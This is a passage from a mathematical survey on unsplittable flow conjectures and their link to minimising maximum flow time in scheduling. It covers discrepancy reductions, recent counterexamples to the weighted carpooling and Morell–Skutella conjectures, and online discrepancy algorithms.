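*Pinning on Tight Cuts* reduces this to 2. Its algorithm looks for a tight cut, which divides the vertices into two groups such that the demand between them equals the capacity of the edges between them. In any fractional flow that fits, the demands between the groups use all of that capacity, so demands within a group can't use those edges. The algorithm can therefore solve two smaller problems and join the resulting paths at the cut. The paper also constructs outerplanar instances that require an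 excess arbitrarily close to 4/3·d_max, whereas 1.3·d_max always suffices on a ring.

These results don't include costs, and they limit only how much loads increase, not how much they decrease. The chords give demands more routes, so the loads on opposite edges of the outer ring no longer have a fixed sum. The argument that made Däubel's bound two-sided therefore fails, and the cost theorem does not apply directly to the new bound of 2·d_max.

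The earlier cost-preserving result for series–parallel digraphs doesn't cover these networks either, because it depends on the directions of the arcs. For undirected series–parallel networks, the best bound that *Pinning on Tight Cuts* cites is twice the capacity plus 7.2·d_max, and that bound also ignores costs. It is still open, even without costs, whether some constant multiple of d_max is enough for every planar network with all endpoints on the outer boundary.

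## Scheduling problems linked to these conjectures

Morell and Skutella pointed out that their conjecture would help with a scheduling problem in which jobs arrive over time and several machines share the work. A job's flow time is the time between its arrival and its completion, and is unrelated to network flows. The aim is to assign the jobs so that the longest flow time is as short as possible.

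As with routing, a planner can first solve a fractional version, where machine i does a share x_ij of job j, and then round it so that each job runs on one machine. If all jobs arrive at once, only the total load of each machine matters, and Shmoys–Tardos rounding keeps it close to the fractional load. If jobs keep arriving, errors can build up. Bansal, Rohwedder and Svensson (2022), in *Flow Time Scheduling and Prefix Beck-Fiala*, give the example of a batch that arrives every T hours and keeps every machine busy for exactly T hours. A rounding that overloads the same machine by one hour per batch leaves it 100 hours behind after 100 batches, so the rounding must keep every machine's load close to its fractional load after every job.

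### From machines to a network

Liu and Reis describe the network in *Weighted Chairman Assignment and Flow-Time Scheduling*. The jobs are numbered 1 to n in order of arrival, and job j has length d_j. Each machine i becomes a chain of arcs s → i_n → … → i_2 → i_1. Job j becomes a terminal with demand d_j, and an arc leads to it from vertex i_j of every machine i that may run it.

If job j uses machine i, it travels down the chain and leaves at i_j. The arc into i_t carries exactly the jobs among the first t that run on machine i, so its load is the machine's total load after job t. An unsplittable flow assigns each job to one machine, and its error on that arc is the machine's error after job t.

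For example, suppose there are three jobs of 4, 3 and 3 hours, and x assigns half of each to machine A and half to machine B. The arcs of each chain then carry 2, 3.5 and 5 hours. If A takes the first and third jobs and B takes the second, the arcs carry 4, 4 and 7 hours in A's chain and 0, 3 and 3 hours in B's. Each of these loads differs from the load in x by at most 2 hours.

This network only works if a job has the same length on every machine allowed to run it, because a terminal has the same demand whichever path it uses. For such jobs, the Morell–Skutella conjecture implies the weighted carpooling conjecture, named after the problem of sharing out the driving fairly in a carpool. It states that for every fractional assignment x there is an assignment y (y_ij is 1 if machine i runs job j and 0 otherwise) that uses only machines with a positive share of the job and satisfies

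|Σ_{j≤t} d_j·(y_ij − x_ij)| ≤ d_max for every machine i and every t.

In a more general version, the length d_ij may depend on the machine. Bérczi and colleagues call this the prefix-constrained assignment problem. They credit Bansal and colleagues with the conjecture that, for some constant C, an error of C times the largest length is always enough.

### Why small errors keep flow times short

Let r_j be the arrival time of job j. The fractional problem is to find the smallest T for which some x satisfies

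Σ_{j=s..t} d_j·x_ij ≤ (r_t − r_s) + T

for every machine i and every run of consecutive jobs s to t. Any schedule whose longest flow time is T satisfies this, because the machine has to do all of these jobs between r_s and r_t + T. The smallest T is therefore at most OPT, the best possible longest flow time.

Suppose a rounding keeps every error within C·d_max. A run of jobs is the difference between two initial segments of the list, so its load on any machine rises by at most 2C·d_max. Since the longest job takes d_max on its own, d_max is at most OPT. After rounding, jobs s to t therefore put at most

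(r_t − r_s) + (2C + 1)·OPT

on any machine. Now let every machine do its jobs in order of arrival. Take any job t, and let s be the job that ended its machine's last idle period before t. The machine has worked without a break since r_s, only on jobs from s to t, so it finishes job t by r_t + (2C + 1)·OPT.

If the rounding is efficient, a constant C would thus give a constant-factor algorithm, and C = 1 would give a factor of 3. The argument also works for machine-dependent lengths if we forbid assignments with d_ij > T from the start.

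The proof needs only an upper bound on how far loads rise. If no run of jobs exceeds its fractional load by more than α·d_max, the factor is α + 1, regardless of how far other loads fall.

### Choosing signs instead of machines

Discrepancy theory studies how evenly one can divide a collection of objects. One of its standard problems is to give each vector in a list a plus or minus sign so that no coordinate of the sum is large. Bansal and colleagues translated the rounding of jobs into this problem.

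Suppose x splits every job equally between two machines. Job j then becomes a vector with one coordinate per machine. The entry for the first machine is half the job's length there, the entry for the second is minus half its length there, and all other entries are zero. A plus sign assigns the job to the first machine and a minus sign to the second. The signed sum of the first t vectors gives every machine's error after job t.

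If the longest job has length 1, the absolute values of the entries in each vector add up to at most 1. Beck and Fiala proved in 1981 that for such vectors, some choice of signs keeps every coordinate of the full sum between −2 and 2. The prefix Beck–Fiala conjecture is that some choice of signs also keeps the coordinates of all the partial sums within a universal constant bound at once.

For other shares, the rounding follows the halving method that Traub and colleagues used on planar networks. Each stage assigns signs to pieces of jobs that are split equally between two machines, and the errors from all stages total at most twice the bound for the last stage.

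The translation also works in reverse. Given a list of vectors with two nonzero entries of opposite sign, Bansal and colleagues release one job per time step that can run on either of two machines, along with filler jobs that can each run on only one. Splitting the two-machine job equally gives every machine exactly one unit of work per time step. An assignment with a small maximum flow time then gives the vectors signs for which no machine's total rises far over any stretch of consecutive vectors. A constant bound on the gap between the fractional and the true optimum is therefore equivalent to a constant bound on these rises.

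### When every job may use every machine

Liu and Reis proved in November 2025 that an error of d_max is enough when each job can run on any machine and has the same length on all of them. Their algorithm goes through the jobs in order. A machine is a candidate for job t if its fractional load, including its share of job t, is at least its actual load so far. A machine's deadline is the time when its actual load would fall d_max behind its fractional load if it received no more jobs. The algorithm gives job t to the candidate with the earliest deadline.

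No machine gets more than d_max ahead, because a candidate's actual load was at most its fractional load before it received the job. To see that none falls more than d_max behind, suppose one does at time t. Some other machine must then be ahead, and that machine received its last job even though the machine's deadline was later than t. Let t′ be the last time the algorithm made such a choice, and let I be the set of machines whose deadlines at t′ were no later than t.

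- No machine in I was a candidate at t′, or the algorithm would have preferred it. All of them were therefore ahead of their fractional loads.
- Every job after t′ went to a machine in I.
- At time t, no machine in I is ahead of its fractional load.

The fractional work of the machines in I after t′ must then exceed the total length of all jobs after t′, which is impossible.

With slightly different rules, the error for m machines is at most (1 − 1/(2m − 2)) · d_max. Liu and Reis also give examples with equal jobs where no assignment has a smaller error.

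The proof requires every machine to be available to every job. Before job t is assigned, the fractional loads including job t exceed the actual loads by d_t in total, so some machine is always a candidate. But if job t can use only some machines, the actual loads on all of those may already exceed their fractional loads.

The method still handles one kind of restriction, in which each machine closes at a fixed time and accepts only jobs that arrive before then. Liu and Reis apply their algorithm to the jobs in reverse order, so that the machines open late instead of closing early. The algorithm never uses a machine before the fractional solution does, so it respects these opening times. The longest flow time is then at most 3 − 1/(m − 1) times the optimum.

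The usual greedy rule, which gives each arriving job to the machine with the least remaining work, guarantees a factor of 3 − 2/m when machines are identical and never close. It can do much worse when machines close. Suppose there are four machines and four batches arrive in quick succession: four jobs of 15 minutes, three of 20, two of 30 and one of 60. One machine closes after each batch. The greedy rule spreads each batch over the machines still open, so the last machine ends up with 15 + 20 + 30 + 60 = 125 minutes of work. Giving each whole batch to the machine about to close limits every machine to 60 minutes. With m machines, the ratio between these two maximum loads grows like log m.

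### The counterexample to weighted carpooling

In August 2026, Bérczi and colleagues disproved the weighted carpooling conjecture with a family of instances, one for each whole number k ≥ 4. This also disproves the Morell–Skutella conjecture, which includes the carpooling conjecture as a special case. The flow network described earlier is their simpler counterexample to the Morell–Skutella conjecture.

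Each instance has one common machine and k blocks. A block consists of six jobs and three machines of its own, A, B and C. For k = 4, every block divides its jobs as follows:

| Job | Length | Common machine | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | – | 13 | 30 | – |
| 2 | 29 | – | 15 | – | 14 |
| 3 | 43 | 27 | 16 | – | – |
| 4 | 43 | – | 29 | – | 14 |
| 5 | 43 | 27 | – | – | 16 |
| 6 | 43 | – | – | 14 | 29 |

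The common machine's fractional load rises by 54 per block. If it runs only one of jobs 3 and 5, its actual load rises by 43, so it falls 11 behind. Four such blocks leave it at least 44 behind, more than the permitted 43. To avoid this, it has to run both jobs in at least one block. But then one of that block's own machines has an error of 44, whatever happens to the other four jobs:

| Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 4 | Job 6 | Machine and time | Fractional load | Actual load |
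|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | either | either | A after job 2 | 28 | 72 |
| B | C | either | either | A after job 3 | 44 | 0 |
| B | A | C | either | A after job 4 | 73 | 29 |
| B | A | A | either | C after job 5 | 44 | 0 |
| A | C | C | either | C after job 4 | 28 | 72 |
| A | C | A | B | C after job 6 | 73 | 29 |
| A | C | A | C | B after job 6 | 44 | 0 |

For general k, the common machine falls 11 behind in each block where it runs only one of the two jobs, so after k such blocks it is at least 11k behind. If it runs both jobs in any block, the error is also at least 11k. The longest job has length 10k + 3, so the ratio of this error bound to the longest job is 11k/(10k + 3), which is about 1.02 for k = 4 and approaches 1.1 as k grows. At k = 3, the error bound and the longest job are both 33, so there is no contradiction.

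A two-sided error bound for all such instances therefore needs C ≥ 1.1, and the argument with 2C + 1 can no longer give a factor below 3.2. But the counterexample does not rule out a factor of 3, because flow times depend only on how far loads rise. For k = 4, consider this assignment:

| Blocks | Common machine | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 3 | 1, 4 | 6 | 2, 5 |
| Last | 3, 5 | 1, 4 | none | 2, 6 |

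The only error above 43 occurs in the last block, where machine B stays idle and ends 44 behind. No machine's load exceeds its fractional load by more than 32 over any run of consecutive jobs. For this instance α is therefore 32/43, whereas a factor of 3 requires only α ≤ 2. This calculation is not in Bérczi and colleagues' paper. It is unknown whether α = 2 is always possible.

An allowance of α = 1 would give a factor of 2, but the analogous two-sided bound is false even when all jobs are equal and can be assigned to any machine. Liu and Reis found by computer that if 100 equal jobs are each split 1, 48 and 51 percent among three machines, every assignment of whole jobs has an error of at least 1.32 jobs on some run.

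### Machine-dependent lengths

Liu and Reis also conjectured that an error of at most the largest job length is enough when lengths depend on the machine, as long as every job may use every machine. Bérczi and colleagues report that Angus Muffatti disproved this in 2026 with the help of AI. The constant 1 is therefore correct when each job has the same length on every machine and may use any machine, but it fails if we drop either condition.

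Another conjecture by Liu and Reis appears to be open. It concerns jobs that each need a fixed number of machines at once, with equal lengths and no machine restrictions. Their most general conjecture also allows restricted machines and machine-dependent lengths. It is false because it includes both refuted conjectures as special cases.

None of these disproofs rules out a larger constant. Since carpooling is a special case of the flow problem, a proof of the Morell–Skutella conjecture with 2·d_max would give C = 2. If the rounding is efficient, the longest flow time would then be at most five times the optimum for jobs that have the same length on every permitted machine.

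### The best known ratio

When job lengths depend on the machine, the best known algorithm finds a schedule whose longest flow time is at most O(√log n) times the optimum. No polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor below 3/2 unless P = NP, even when all jobs arrive at once.

The square root comes from Banaszczyk's 2012 theorem that some choice of signs keeps all partial sums in the prefix Beck–Fiala problem within O(√log n). In 2022, Bansal and colleagues used it to prove that the fractional and true optima differ by at most this factor. But Banaszczyk's proof does not show how to find the signs efficiently, so they could estimate the optimum but not construct a matching schedule. The best algorithm, from 2015, had a factor of O(log n). In April 2026, *Near-Optimal Constructive Bounds for ℓ2 Prefix Discrepancy and Steinitz Problems* still described an efficient version of Banaszczyk's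 bound for a more general class of vectors as "widely open".

Aden-Ali (2026), in *Optimal Online Discrepancy Minimization in Linear Time*, solved this problem two months later with an algorithm that GPT-5.5 Pro found. The algorithm runs three random walks. For each new vector v, every walk moves by +v, by −v or not at all, with probabilities that keep its position normally distributed. The algorithm coordinates the three moves so that they add up to +v or −v, which determines the sign given to v. The walks' starting positions add up to zero, so every partial sum of the signed vectors is the sum of three normally distributed vectors. Such vectors rarely have large coordinates, so with high probability the largest coordinate of any partial sum over n steps is only of order √log n. Combined with the 2022 reduction, this gives the current algorithm for flow times.

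Aden-Ali's algorithm fixes each sign before seeing the next vector. No algorithm that works this way can guarantee a constant bound, even for vectors with two nonzero entries, for which Liu and Reis cite a lower bound of order ∛log n. An algorithm with a constant bound would have to take later jobs into account, which rounding can do because the fractional solution already covers the whole list.

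An approach that works for equal lengths also fails for unequal ones. Bansal and colleagues describe a game in which two players take turns choosing signs. One player tries to control the sums of the vectors' first nonzero entries, and the other tries to control the sums of their second nonzero entries. If all nonzero entries are 1 or −1, each player can keep the relevant partial sums within 4 whatever the other does, so the combined sums stay within 8. With fractional entries, an opponent can force a partial sum of order log n/log log n.

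The prefix Komlós conjecture, a stronger conjecture about partial sums, was disproved in 2026. It allows any vectors of Euclidean length at most 1, and Bansal and colleagues had considered a constant bound plausible. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (Hollom, 2026) presents a counterexample by Kintali, with vectors in d dimensions for which every choice of signs gives some partial sum of size at least a constant times √log d. An AI system proved that a constant bound does hold for the full sum alone.

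Kintali's result doesn't settle the scheduling conjectures. The absolute values of a unit vector's entries can add up to √d, and dividing by √d to meet the Beck–Fiala condition could shrink the forced sum to almost nothing. Vectors that come from jobs also have only two nonzero entries, and whether a constant bound exists for them remains open.
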